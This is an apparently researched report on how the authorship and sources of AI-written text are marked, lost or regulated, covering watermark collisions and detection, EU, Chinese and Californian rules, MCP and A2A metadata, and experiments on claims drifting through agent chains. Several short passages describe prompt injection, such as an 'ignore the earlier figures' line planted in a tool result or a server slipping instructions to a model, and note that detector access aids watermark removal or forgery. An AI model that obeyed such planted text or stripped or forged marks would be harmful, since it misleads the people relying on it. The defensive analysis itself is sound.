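| Gemini rewrites it as a report | No mark | Mark |
| Claude corrects the grammar | Probably no mark | Mark |
| Claude translates the report into German | Mark | No mark |

Someone who tests the German version will learn that Claude was involved, but not that Gemini wrote the report. After a full rewrite, the watermark identifies only the last model to choose the words, not where the content came from.

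Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Overlap*, tested what happens when two marks compete. They marked texts with a weak green-list watermark, which a detector found 99.9% of the time, and then had a model paraphrase them:

| Paraphrasing model's own watermark | First mark found | Second mark found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | – |
| Weak | 52.8% | 19.8% |
| Strong | 4.1% | 97.4% |

A strong second watermark almost wiped out the first. When both were weak, detectors found the first in only about half the texts and the second in a fifth, so some texts with two machine authors probably had no detectable watermark. This problem is likely to grow as more providers adopt watermarks, because each model that rewrites a text may add its own.

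The survey *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) calls this "watermark collision" and suggests putting different marks in different parts of a document, such as the title, abstract and main text. That might help when several models edit a document in turn, but less when an agent condenses one into a paragraph.

Rewriting can also add a watermark to material that a person created. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) does this deliberately, using models to rephrase existing text, including passages from Project Gutenberg books. If a detector flags a rephrased passage from a novel, it correctly identifies the wording as a model's, even though the novelist created the story.

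Using the same provider throughout would avoid the clash between keys, but the watermark wouldn't show which agent wrote the text. Two agents that run on Claude would normally leave the same mark unless each had its own key.

### Who can check for a mark

To check a text for a watermark, an agent needs a detector with the right key, and each provider has its own. Anthropic says its key can't be used to tell whether a different AI wrote a text, even if that AI also uses a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues found no shared interface for checking all the providers' marks at once. In a study of marking techniques, the European Commission (2026) used five criteria, including interoperability, which is whether a single detection approach could feasibly work for any provider and any technology.

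Without a shared detection service, the receiving agent would have to ask every provider in turn to check the text. That would be slow and would send possibly confidential text to several companies. If ten detectors each flag 1% of unmarked texts, and their mistakes are independent, almost 10% of human-written texts would also be flagged by at least one of them. A shared service would need stricter thresholds to correct for this, so it would miss more marked text.

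At present, most agents can't run any of these checks. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and similar groups, and for selected companies that have to check their own Claude output. Its free public checker only reads the content credentials in files. OpenAI lets researchers and expert organisations apply to use its detector, which reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark. Google has released SynthID-Text's code, but outsiders still can't check Gemini text without Google's key. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule*, quotes Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, who was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

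Outsiders have trouble establishing even that a watermark exists. Desyatirikov (*Watermark Claims Under Test*, 2026) repeatedly asked Claude models to write a sentence containing a 40-digit number and end it with one of four fruits, changing only the number's last digit. A watermark should make the most common fruit depend on that digit in the same way across different sentences. In September, before Anthropic watermarked Claude Sonnet 5, that fruit's share of answers varied by 12 percentage points between digits. In November, after Anthropic had listed the model as watermarked, the share varied by 47 points, in a pattern that closely matched another watermarked Claude model's. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had also listed as watermarked by then, showed almost no change. In a similar test of another developer's model, which had no watermark, the share had varied by 59 points. Desyatirikov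 considers a watermark the most likely explanation for the Sonnet result, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm it.

Outsiders also can't verify what the key identifies. Anthropic says that the watermark can't be traced to a person or organisation. Nemecek and colleagues have no evidence to the contrary, but they point out that a provider could give each customer a separate key without anyone outside the company knowing. They want independent auditors to inspect how providers manage their keys.

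Providers have a reason to keep watermark detectors private, since access to one can help people remove a watermark or forge one on text the model never wrote, according to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026). The paper proposes a compromise that uses two keys. The provider offers a public detector for one key and keeps the other private for a stricter test when someone disputes a result. In experiments, the private test caught most of the forgeries that had passed the public detector.

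*DHMark* (2026) proposes a cryptographic scheme in which anyone can verify a mark but only an authorised provider can create one. An agent could then check a text without asking the provider's permission. By design, a positive result shows only that the text contains an authorised mark, not whether the provider's model wrote the whole document or whether someone has changed it since.

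## Which AI outputs the law requires to be marked

In the EU, whether a machine-written text needs a mark depends largely on whether a person will see it. Messages between agents are mostly exempt, and so is source code, even though people read it. China and California also have marking rules, but they leave out different kinds of output.

### Who has to mark what

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The mark can be a content credential or a watermark. Providers must also give people a way to detect it.

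The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), with its July guidelines on Article 50, explains that a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into use there under their own name. Companies outside the EU count too if people use the system's output in the EU. If the company with the heating report built its own set of agents, it would probably be the provider of that system, even if every agent ran on Claude. It could rely on Anthropic's watermark, but it would have to show that the result complied with the law. Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to a general-purpose model sold on its own, although the Commission encourages model developers to add marks.

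The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, extended the deadline to 2 December for systems already on the market. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, noted the end of that grace period and possible fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Providers don't have to mark anything their systems generated before 2 August. That exempts most of the machine-written web pages that Visokay and colleagues counted that month.

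### What the guidelines leave out

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. For now, though, they are the best indication of how regulators will read it. Four of their exclusions matter most for AI systems that read each other's output:

- **Messages between agents.** Providers don't have to mark output that is meant only for other machines, provided that software processes it automatically and no person perceives it.
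- **Reasoning and actions.** An agent's intermediate reasoning doesn't count as synthetic content, and neither does an action such as a web request.
- **Source code.** This exclusion also covers configuration files and any comments that are an integral part of the code.
- **Closed production workflows.** When a studio uses AI to make a film, a game or an advertisement, only the final output needs a mark.

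The European Commission says Article 50(2) doesn't target content that people aren't meant to see, interpret, verify or act on, mainly because the article exists to protect people from deception by helping them recognize AI-generated content.

That reason fits the exclusion for agent messages well, since it no longer applies once a person perceives the message. The reason fits the exclusion for source code less well, because programmers read code all the time, yet the exclusion covers code meant for a computer to run whether or not anyone reads it.

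A provider also doesn't have to mark text that its system has only translated or corrected for grammar, but it does have to mark summaries and substantial rewrites. Because translations are exempt, a watermarked report could lose its mark when it is translated into German, and the translation system's provider wouldn't have to add a new one. Some providers, such as Anthropic, mark translations anyway.

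Even where Article 50(2) applies, it requires very little information. The guidelines state that providers don't have to keep a full provenance chain showing where content came from and how it changed. A mark showing only that the content is AI-generated can be enough.

### What the code of practice adds

The act leaves the choice of marking method largely to providers. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, provided the details in June 2026. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance because the Commission judged it adequate on 8 July (Morais Leitão, *Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two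 Chinese developers of openly available models, had not.

Signatories generally have to mark images, audio, video, and text in structured files such as PDFs or Word documents with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Free-form text, such as a chat reply, can't hold metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens doesn't need a watermark. The two kinds of text are hard to tell apart on the web, because the code's glossary lists HTML files as an example of structured text and the words shown on a website as an example of free-form text.

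The metadata only has to record whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The code encourages signatories to add the name of the system, the provider and the time. The model's name and logging are optional.

The provision closest to the problem of AI systems reading each other's work is Measure 1.2. It applies when a signatory's system takes in marked content and transforms it into an output. The signatory must then "retain, and abstain from intentionally altering or removing, existing metadata markings". This comes with several qualifiers:

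- The overall commitment is to make "best efforts".
- It applies only as far as retaining the mark is technically feasible and open standards make the mark recognisable.
- Signatories may change or replace metadata in good faith where they need to keep it accurate and functional, or for purposes such as security audits and research.
- Signatories don't become responsible for marks that third parties attached.

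The duty to retain marks doesn't extend to watermarks. Measure 1.2 does bar signatories from offering tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks. That would rule out a dedicated watermark remover, but not a chatbot that destroys a watermark while rewriting a paragraph. A duty to preserve watermarks would be hard to impose, since a model can't deliberately preserve a watermark it has no key to detect.

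Measure 1.2 should therefore help more with pictures than with text. If a signatory's model adds snow to the AI-generated picture of a heat pump, the editing tool should keep the original's credential where it can. A chain of plain-text messages has no metadata to retain. If an agent reads a marked Word file and answers in a chat window, retaining the file's metadata may not be feasible because the answer has no field for it.

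The code (Bontcheva and colleagues) also begins to address the lack of a shared detector. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They could agree on a common way to query each other's detectors, or put a public signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use. For free-form text, however, the code lets signatories restrict detection to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists and researchers. An ordinary company's agent would probably not qualify.

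### The heating report, step by step

Suppose that the company is based in the EU, built its agents after the rules took effect, and has nobody reading the messages between them. The rules would then apply roughly as follows:

| Handover | Machine-readable mark required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent sends a search request | No | It is an action that nobody is meant to see |
| Research agent sends the finding to the summary agent | No | Only another agent receives it |
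| Summary agent sends "sales rose 12%" to the report agent | No | Only another agent receives it |
| Report agent gives the report to the editor | Yes | A person reads it |
| Editor publishes the report | No new mark | The editor isn't an AI system |
| Crawler copies the web page | No new mark | The crawler doesn't generate content |
| New model, trained on the copy, answers a user | Yes | It is new output that a person reads |

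The law requires a mark at only one of the first six handovers, and by then the text no longer mentions the survey of 400 installers. The mark shows that a machine wrote the report, which the editor already knew. A later reader might learn this from the mark, but not that two other agents had handled the figure.

The exemption for business-to-business systems wouldn't let the company avoid this mark. That exemption requires the output to be strictly technical, intended for a limited group of professionals inside the organisations involved, and not meant for anyone outside. A report for the company's website doesn't meet the last condition.

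Once the report is published, the mark has little legal protection. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and encourages others who distribute content to do the same, but Article 50 doesn't require it.

Article 50(4) imposes a different duty on organisations that use AI professionally. They must visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, lists environmental protection and economic developments among those matters, so a report on heat-pump sales could well qualify. The company can leave out the label if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance of the text, not just its spelling, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

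The exception makes sense if the editor can check what she is reading. In this case, she would have to notice that "sales rose 12%" lacked a source and look for one. If she didn't, the public would see an unlabeled report with a figure whose origin nobody at the company had checked.

### When exempt text is published or used for training

An agent's message can be exempt when it is written but reach the public later. The company might post its summary agent's messages as research notes, or an engineer might paste a few into a public bug report. People would then perceive the text, so the exclusion would no longer fit. An ordinary text watermark influences the model's word choices as it writes, so the company couldn't add one afterward while keeping the same words. It could still attach metadata to a file or have a model with a watermark rephrase the messages.

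A provider that can't rule out publication would therefore do better to mark every output when generating it, as Anthropic does with text from its API. OpenAI's API makes the watermark optional, so an exempt message may well have no mark if someone later publishes it.

The visible-label rule suits this situation better because it applies at publication. Under the guidelines, text generated before 2 August 2026 but published later needs a label. By the same logic, an agent's message should need one when it is published, if it concerns a matter of public interest and nobody has reviewed it. The research notes might qualify, but most bug reports wouldn't.

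Source code has no equivalent safeguard. The exclusion still applies when a developer publishes a whole repository of AI-written code, so anyone who later collects the code to train a model would have to rely on voluntary records, such as a commit trailer or Agent Trace.

Some machine-written text is used for training without being published. If one model writes examples and software feeds them directly to another model, the examples seem to meet the conditions of the machine-to-machine exclusion. Measure 1.2 is also unlikely to apply, because it concerns content that a system transforms into an output, which describes editing a picture much better than training a model. The AI Act has separate rules on documenting training data, including a summary of the content used, but a summary doesn't mark the individual texts.

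### China and California

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, cover text as well as images, audio and video. They require visible labels in many cases, along with a hidden label in the file's metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a number for the content. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. Because the mandatory hidden label goes in a file's metadata, a plain-text message between two agents has no obvious place for it.

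The larger difference from the EU is what China requires of platforms. A platform must check the metadata of what users upload and show a notice if the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated. If the metadata has no such label, the platform must still mark the content as possibly AI-generated when the user declares that it is, or as suspected AI-generated when the platform finds other signs. The platform must also add its own name or code to the metadata, which records one step in the content's distribution but not the earlier content that a model drew on.

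California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so every handover in the heating example would fall outside it. It applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. Under amendments passed in 2025, their duties began on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. They must embed a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. These details go beyond what the EU code requires and would help identify which system made a picture.

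From January 2027, California will also prohibit large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, as far as technically feasible. This kind of rule addresses the failure The Washington Post found when it tested eight platforms. The EU only encourages preserving marks, which is weaker than China's or California's approach.

### The case for and against the exclusions

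The Commission accepts that the burden of marking can be out of proportion to its benefit for readers. That argument is strong for messages between agents. Many are too short for a watermark, and the receiving agent usually can't check for one. A company's own execution log is also much more useful than a mark that only identifies a message as AI-generated, so requiring the mark as well would add work without giving the company any new information.

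The main objection to this exclusion is that people can rely on a text without seeing it. Nobody reads the summary agent's message, yet its missing source affects everyone who reads the report. An agent might also reject a supplier or set a price because of another agent's message, affecting people who never learn that the message existed. The Commission wants people to be able to judge what they are exposed to, and an exclusion based on who reads the words leaves out this indirect exposure.

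Even so, removing the exclusion for agent messages would do little to solve the problem. The decision not to require a provenance chain matters more. An agent can often already infer that a machine wrote a message from another agent, but it can't infer where the content came from, and Article 50(2) doesn't require a mark to include that. In the heating example, marking the finding and the summary would still have left the report agent without the survey of 400 installers.

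That choice also makes sense because a full chain would raise the same privacy problems as a detailed content credential. The guidelines say that marking shouldn't involve processing information about the content's creator, and that providers should delete other personal data once they no longer need it for detection. A narrower duty to pass on the public source of a factual claim would avoid most of these problems, but a law imposing that duty would not address whether a machine wrote the words.

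The exclusion for source code is harder to defend. Watermarks work badly in code, but developers can already record machine authorship in other ways with fairly little effort. People read published code and developers train models on it, so requiring metadata for it would preserve information about authorship that is otherwise easy to lose.

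## What agent protocols record about authorship

EU law exempts most messages between agents from marking, so any record of who wrote them depends on the software that carries them. Much of that software follows one of two open protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data, and *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) calls it a de facto standard for doing so. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents, including ones that different companies built. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* (A2A Protocol) lists 1.0.0 as the latest release. Both protocols can give a receiver some information about the sender, but neither has a standard field for who wrote the words in an ordinary message.

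### What an MCP result contains

In MCP, the client is the software on the model's side, and the server is a program that offers tools. The client sends a request with a tool's name and inputs, and the server returns a result. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), which covers the current version, dated 28 July 2026, requires every request to include the protocol version and the optional features that the client supports. It recommends but does not require including the client's name in requests and the server's name in results.

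The July version of the Model Context Protocol at least made the server's name easier to keep. The maintainers removed the opening handshake between client and server and moved identification into the individual messages (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A result saved to a file can now include the name of the server that produced it.

The names are self-reported, though, and the protocol doesn't verify them. They are meant for display, logging and debugging, not for security decisions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) adds that server names may not be unique, so two unrelated servers could both be called `research-agent`. The client can identify which one it contacted, but someone who later reads the saved result may not be able to.

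The content has even less information attached. In the Model Context Protocol schema, a piece of text in a result needs only a type and the text itself. Optional annotations cover its intended audience, importance on a scale from 0 to 1, and date of last change. There is no field for its author, model or source. A server can include a link to a file, or a copy of the file with its address, but that doesn't show that the text derives from the file.

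One MCP feature, *sampling*, does record which model wrote something. It lets a server ask the client to have a model write some text, and the reply must include the model's name. The maintainers deprecated sampling in July, so new software shouldn't adopt it, and they can remove it after at least twelve months. In January, Maloyan and Namiot had criticised it on security grounds because it doesn't authenticate where a request came from, which could let a server slip instructions to the client's model.

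The recommended replacement for sampling is for servers to call a model provider directly, which makes machine authorship harder to see. With sampling, the client arranges the model call, so it can identify the resulting text as machine-written. A server that calls a model directly can return the text as an ordinary tool result, and the client may have no indication that a language model wrote it.

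### What an A2A message contains

An A2A message has an ID, a role and one or more parts that hold the content. Google Cloud's *Message* specifies that the message's creator must supply the ID. Docs.rs' *Struct Message*, the documentation for a software library that implements A2A, describes the role as the "Message author role", but the role has only two values apart from "unspecified". According to Docs.rs' *ra2a 0.10.1*, which documents another part of the A2A software, `User` means the client that makes the request and `Agent` means the service that answers it. The role therefore doesn't distinguish a program that forwards someone else's text from a person who typed their own.

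The table compares the two protocols on the information that a reader of the heating report would need.

| Information | MCP tool result | A2A message |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Server's name and version, optional and unverified | Role, which gives the side but not a name |
| Who wrote the words | Absent | Absent |
| What they derive from | No dedicated field; links to files are optional | No dedicated field; references to other tasks are optional |
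| Custom information | `_meta`, optional | `metadata`, optional |

Developers can add custom information to fill the gaps. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* shows that A2A also has a formal system of extensions, which an agent can list among its capabilities. Two companies could therefore agree on an authorship extension without waiting for a new version of the protocol, but a third company couldn't use it unless its software supported the extension.

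A2A needs such a field more than MCP does. The A2A Protocol specification describes the agents it connects as "potentially opaque", and one of its goals is to let them cooperate without access to each other's internals. Companies have good commercial reasons to want that, but if another company's agent sends the message "sales rose 12%", the recipient can't look through that agent's searches to find the survey of 400 installers. Unless the sender includes the source, the recipient has to ask for it.

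### A verified sender can pass on text of unknown origin

Most current work on agent identity tries to prove who is at the other end of a connection. Recording who wrote the words is a separate problem that needs its own solution.

In A2A, an agent publishes an agent card that describes its identity, capabilities and skills. The publisher can sign the card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the software first puts the card's fields into a fixed order, so that the same card always produces the same bytes, and then signs those bytes. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that signing is optional and that a client that finds a valid signature still has to decide whether to trust the signer. The signature covers only the card, not the messages the agent sends afterwards.

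A credential proves that the program making a connection holds a particular key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using existing security standards for this instead of inventing new ones for AI. According to SecureW2's summary, *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, the March version of the draft treats an agent like any other running program, gives each agent exactly one identifier, and rejects fixed API keys, which work like passwords that anyone can copy.

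A delegation token shows whom an agent is acting for. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers delegation over several hops, as when a user authorises one agent and that agent authorises another.

Suppose the report agent receives "sales rose 12%" from the summary agent. The card has a valid signature, the certificate is in order, and a token shows that the human editor authorised the work. The report agent can use these to confirm who sent the message, but they don't show where the figure came from. Permission passed from the editor down to the research agent, and the figure passed from the trade association's page up through the same agents to the report. A record that the research agent was allowed to search the web doesn't show what it found there.

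Identity still matters for authorship because an author field is of little use if anyone could have filled it in. When a known sender vouches for a record, the recipient at least knows whom to hold responsible if it is false.

Content can also have a reliable record when its sender is unknown. A picture with a C2PA credential can pass through an unidentified agent and still have a signature that anyone can check. MCP sends an image as an encoded copy of its data, so the credential can survive the transfer if the server hasn't already removed it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Posts* (2026), developers are working on an experimental extension that sends large files directly to their destination, bypassing the model, with an optional hash of the file.

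### From a structured result to plain tokens

The more serious losses happen after the message arrives. Suppose the company offers its research agent to its other agents as an MCP tool, and has the server add two custom fields for the author and the source. A result might look like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Heat-pump sales rose 12% last year.",
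      "_meta": {
        "com.example/written-by": "model-a",
        "com.example/source": "Survey of 400 installers"
      }
    }
  ],
  "_meta": {
    "io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo": {
      "name": "research-agent",
      "version": "2.1"
    }
  }
}
```

The result then goes through three steps before another model reads it:

1. The client receives the result with every field intact.
2. The client builds a message for the model. It typically copies the text, adds a role such as "tool" or "user", and includes an ID that links the result to the model's request. In a post on tool annotations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) point out that off-the-shelf clients won't read a custom field they have never heard of. The author and the source therefore usually disappear here.
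3. The model provider's software joins all the messages into one long sequence of tokens. The role becomes a marker near the start of the message, and the words follow it.

| Information | In the MCP result | In the message to the model | In the context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heat-pump sales rose 12% last year." | Yes | Yes | Yes, as tokens |
| Server's name | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
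| Model that wrote the text | Yes, in a custom field | No | No |
| Survey of 400 installers | Yes, in a custom field | No | No |
| Role | No | Yes | Yes, as a marker |

The server did everything right in this example, and the model still receives an unsourced figure.

A developer can avoid this by putting the source in the answer instead of in the metadata. When an MCP tool returns structured data, the specification recommends that the server also include the same data as text. If the structured data has one field for the growth rate and another for its source, both should reach a model that reads the text version.

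MCP has a way to make the source compulsory. A tool can publish an output schema, which describes the fields its results must contain. The server must then follow the schema, and the client should check that it has. The company could therefore require a source from its research tool today without changing the protocol. Checking results against the schema would catch a missing source, but it can't ensure that the source is correct. Including the source also takes up space in the context window, which matters little for a sales figure but could add up for a search tool that returns hundreds of passages.

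### Roles show authority, not authorship

A message's role is usually the only structured information about its origin that reaches the model. The role mainly determines how much weight the model should give to the message's instructions.

In the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, a developer's instructions generally outrank a user's, and tool results have no authority by default. If a web page in a tool result contains the sentence "ignore the earlier figures", the model should treat the sentence as information about the page, not as an instruction. Quoted text and attached files also have no authority by default, even inside a user's message.

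This is a sensible way to rank instructions, but it doesn't sort text by author. A tool result may contain a government table, a colleague's email or another model's estimate, all under the same role.

Text from another agent often arrives in the role meant for a human user, partly because many chat formats were designed for two participants. MCP's schema has just two roles, "user" and "assistant". The assistant is the model itself, so anything from outside has to go under "user". In the schema's examples for sampling, weather reports from a tool appear inside a user message. Similarly, in A2A, an agent that requests work from another agent is the client and therefore the "user".

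A lead agent often delegates work by writing a task for a sub-agent, which the software delivers as a user message so that the sub-agent will follow it. The sub-agent then gives the task a user's authority, even if no person has read it. If the lead agent copied a sentence from a web page into the task, that sentence can gain the same authority. Developers can limit this by putting copied material in quotation marks or a clearly labelled block, so that the sub-agent can tell it apart from the request.

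Machine-written text can end up in the assistant role too. According to its release notes, a client hosted by the Eclipse Foundation shows an A2A agent's final message as a chat message in that role. This makes sense on a screen because the user expects a reply. But if software later passes the same chat history to a different model, that model could treat the other agent's words as its own earlier answer.

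Roles also depend on training, since nothing in the token sequence forces a model to follow them. MCP's maintainers wrote in March that language models can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from instructions an attacker has planted in a web page or email. Maloyan and Namiot found a related weakness when a client uses several MCP servers at once, because trust in one server can pass implicitly to the others. More capable models may get better at following role markers, but a "tool" marker still doesn't indicate whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

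### Logs and labels that could fill the gap

The most mature addition to MCP helps with logs, not with the messages themselves. MCP now reserves three optional fields for OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. The main one, `traceparent`, follows a W3C format, and MCP's documentation gives the example `00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`. The first two digits give the format version. The long string identifies the whole run, the shorter one identifies the step that made the call, and the last two digits show whether the caller is recording it.

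If every agent in the heating example passes these IDs on, the company can join their separate logs into one record of the run. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI provide standard names for details such as the agent and the model that responded. The project still classed those conventions as in development in 2025, and recording the prompts and replies is optional. The combined record can help reconstruct a failure, but the IDs don't give the receiving model any information about the text it is reading.

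MCP already lets a server describe a tool in advance, for example by stating whether it reaches outside sources. That description is the same for every result, so it can't separate a government table from a chatbot's blog post when one search returns both. SEP-1913, a proposal written by developers at GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels to individual results, including each item in a list of search results, according to Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* discussion. One new field, "attribution", would accumulate as data moved between contexts, and a session's sensitivity level could rise but never fall, according to a draft post from the Model Context Protocol (2026).

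For the heating report, accumulating attribution could keep the trade association's name attached to the figure through all three agents. Each client would have to apply the rule, because a model doesn't automatically copy the labels on its sources when it writes a summary.

The main objection to labels like these is that a server can lie. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during an earlier review how a client could use a label that it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. That argument is strong when a label decides whether an agent may delete files without asking, but it is weaker for attribution. Nobody in the heating example lied. The source went missing because no agent had to pass it on, and an honest label would have prevented that. A false attribution can still do harm, so a client should show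 where the label came from and not treat it as proof.

A request on GitHub asks the developers of Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, to standardise fields such as `ai_generated` and `model` for function results. The toolkit already accepts custom metadata, so the purpose of the request is to get everyone to use the same field names. Without shared names, one company might record the model under `model` and another under `written_by`, and neither company's software would recognise the other's field.

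*vCon Generation Provenance* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026) is the proposal that comes closest to a full authorship record. It extends vCon, a format for storing conversations, such as customer service calls, along with any analysis of them. When a model writes a summary of a call, the record must include the model's provider, its name and the time. It can also include the prompt (or a hash of it, if the prompt is confidential), hashes of the output and inputs, and pointers to the parts of the conversation that the model received. The extension covers both machine authorship and lineage, but it doesn't help an agent that sends an ordinary MCP or A2A message.

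McCarthy-Howe submitted the proposal as an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. An Internet-Draft is a working document that expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. The identity proposals from Kasselman and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues are also Internet-Drafts. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), another Internet-Draft, would give agents their own identities and credentials.

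| Work | What it records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MCP client and server names | Software at each end | Adopted, optional |
| MCP fields for OpenTelemetry | Run and calling step | Adopted, optional |
| A2A signed agent cards | Who vouches for an agent's description | Adopted, optional |
| SEP-1913 | Attribution and sensitivity of results | Draft as of March 2026 |
| vCon provenance | Model, time and, optionally, inputs | Internet-Draft, expires 6 December 2026 |
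| Kasselman and colleagues | Agent's identity and permissions | Internet-Draft, expires 7 January 2027 |
| Liu and colleagues | Delegated permissions | Internet-Draft, expires 7 January 2027 |
| Ni and Liu | Agent's identity | Internet-Draft, version 02 expired 1 September 2026 |

SEP-1913 doesn't appear in a Model Context Protocol (MCP) index of proposals with entries up to October 2026. The next version of MCP is due on 30 March 2027, and under the new release schedule a proposal normally has to be final two and a half months before a release. That version therefore looks unlikely to include a standard attribution field. MCP's maintainers suggest that developers test new labels as custom fields, which works best when one organisation runs both the client and the server.

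Even a widely adopted authorship record would depend on the honesty of whoever wrote it. McCarthy-Howe calls the vCon record an assertion, not proof of origin. Slides from an IETF meeting propose signing the record and submitting it to a transparency service, which issues a receipt. The slides describe the receipt as attesting that a named model produced the output, which overstates what the receipt can show. A company that had quietly switched to a cheaper model could sign and submit a record naming the expensive one, and the signature and receipt would both be valid.

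Special hardware can reduce how much a recipient has to take on trust. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an open-source system called cMCP, which checks each tool call against a written policy inside a protected part of a computer and produces a signed record of it. The record is good evidence of which call an agent made and which rules applied, but the tool's answer may still contain text that another model wrote. That model's provider can better confirm authorship because it runs the model and could sign a record when the model produces the text. The signature would reach the next agent only if every client and server along the way passed it on.

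## How source information is lost as agents pass text on

Few agent protocols require a record of where a claim came from, so most pipelines pass on only the text. Cao and Dou (2026) tested how this affects claims in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They sent the same claims through chains of five models twice, once as plain text and once with a record of each claim's source and support.

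### A claim's path through five models

The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. Cao and Dou used only claims labelled "not enough info", which the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. An agent relaying such a claim should keep its meaning and add nothing.

At each of five stages, a model with no memory of earlier stages read the previous output and wrote a short "verified summary" for the next stage. The models were Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, all small and openly available. Some chains used one model throughout, while the mixed chain always used Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite, in that order. Each claim went through each chain three times, with different random seeds.

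To compare an output with the original claim, Cao and Dou used a program that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. Checking both directions gives five possible outcomes. If the original were "Heat-pump sales rose 12% last year", they would look like this:

| Outcome | Example of an output |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | "Sales of heat pumps went up 12% last year." |
| Expanded | "Heat-pump sales rose 12% last year because of subsidies." |
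| Contracted | "Heat-pump sales rose last year." |
| Contradicted | "Heat-pump sales fell last year." |
| Lost | "Many homeowners are interested in heat pumps." |

They also split each output into separate factual details and calculated the share that neither the original claim nor the available evidence supported. In the runs with a record, each agent received the claim together with its support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return all of them in separate fields. Nobody supplied new evidence along the way. The results after the fifth stage were:

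| | Same model, text only | Same model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contracted | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |
| Unsupported share of details | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

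In the same-model chains, about 25% of the claims had changed after the first stage and the other four stages added only 12 percentage points, so a short pipeline is not much safer than a long one.

The mixed chain looks far worse mostly because of a single stage. The share of equivalent claims fell from 79% after Llama to 42% after Mistral. Because the order of the models never changed, the experiment can't show whether Mistral, its position in the chain or the mixing of models caused the drop.

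The improvement with the record is very large, but it's unclear which part of the record produced it, because Cao and Dou didn't test the parts separately. In the mixed chain, every claim was still equivalent to the original after three stages, and the average distance in meaning was 0.000, which suggests that the agents were mostly copying the claims. Having a separate field for the claim may have encouraged this, whatever the other fields contained. Copying works for a single sentence, but an agent that has to condense ten pages can't rely on it.

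The agents didn't always return the record intact. Mistral returned all of it in only 64.60% of cases. Granite, the next model, returned all of the record it received in 99.93% of cases, but this doesn't show that the original record survived the whole chain.

Most importantly, the framework doesn't verify claims. It would preserve a false claim with a misleading source just as well as a true one. The text-only agents couldn't verify claims either, but their instructions asked for a "verified" summary, which may have prompted some of the additions and contradictions. The rates may be much lower for today's leading models.

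Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found what looks like the opposite result. In chains of three larger models that wrote about topics such as photosynthesis, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The result probably differs partly because every agent saw the original prompt and all the earlier outputs, so it didn't depend on the latest version. But the third agent's average score is identical to Llama's average across the whole experiment, so Llama apparently always went last, and the improvement may come from Llama rather than from the extra round of revision.

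### Which details disappear first

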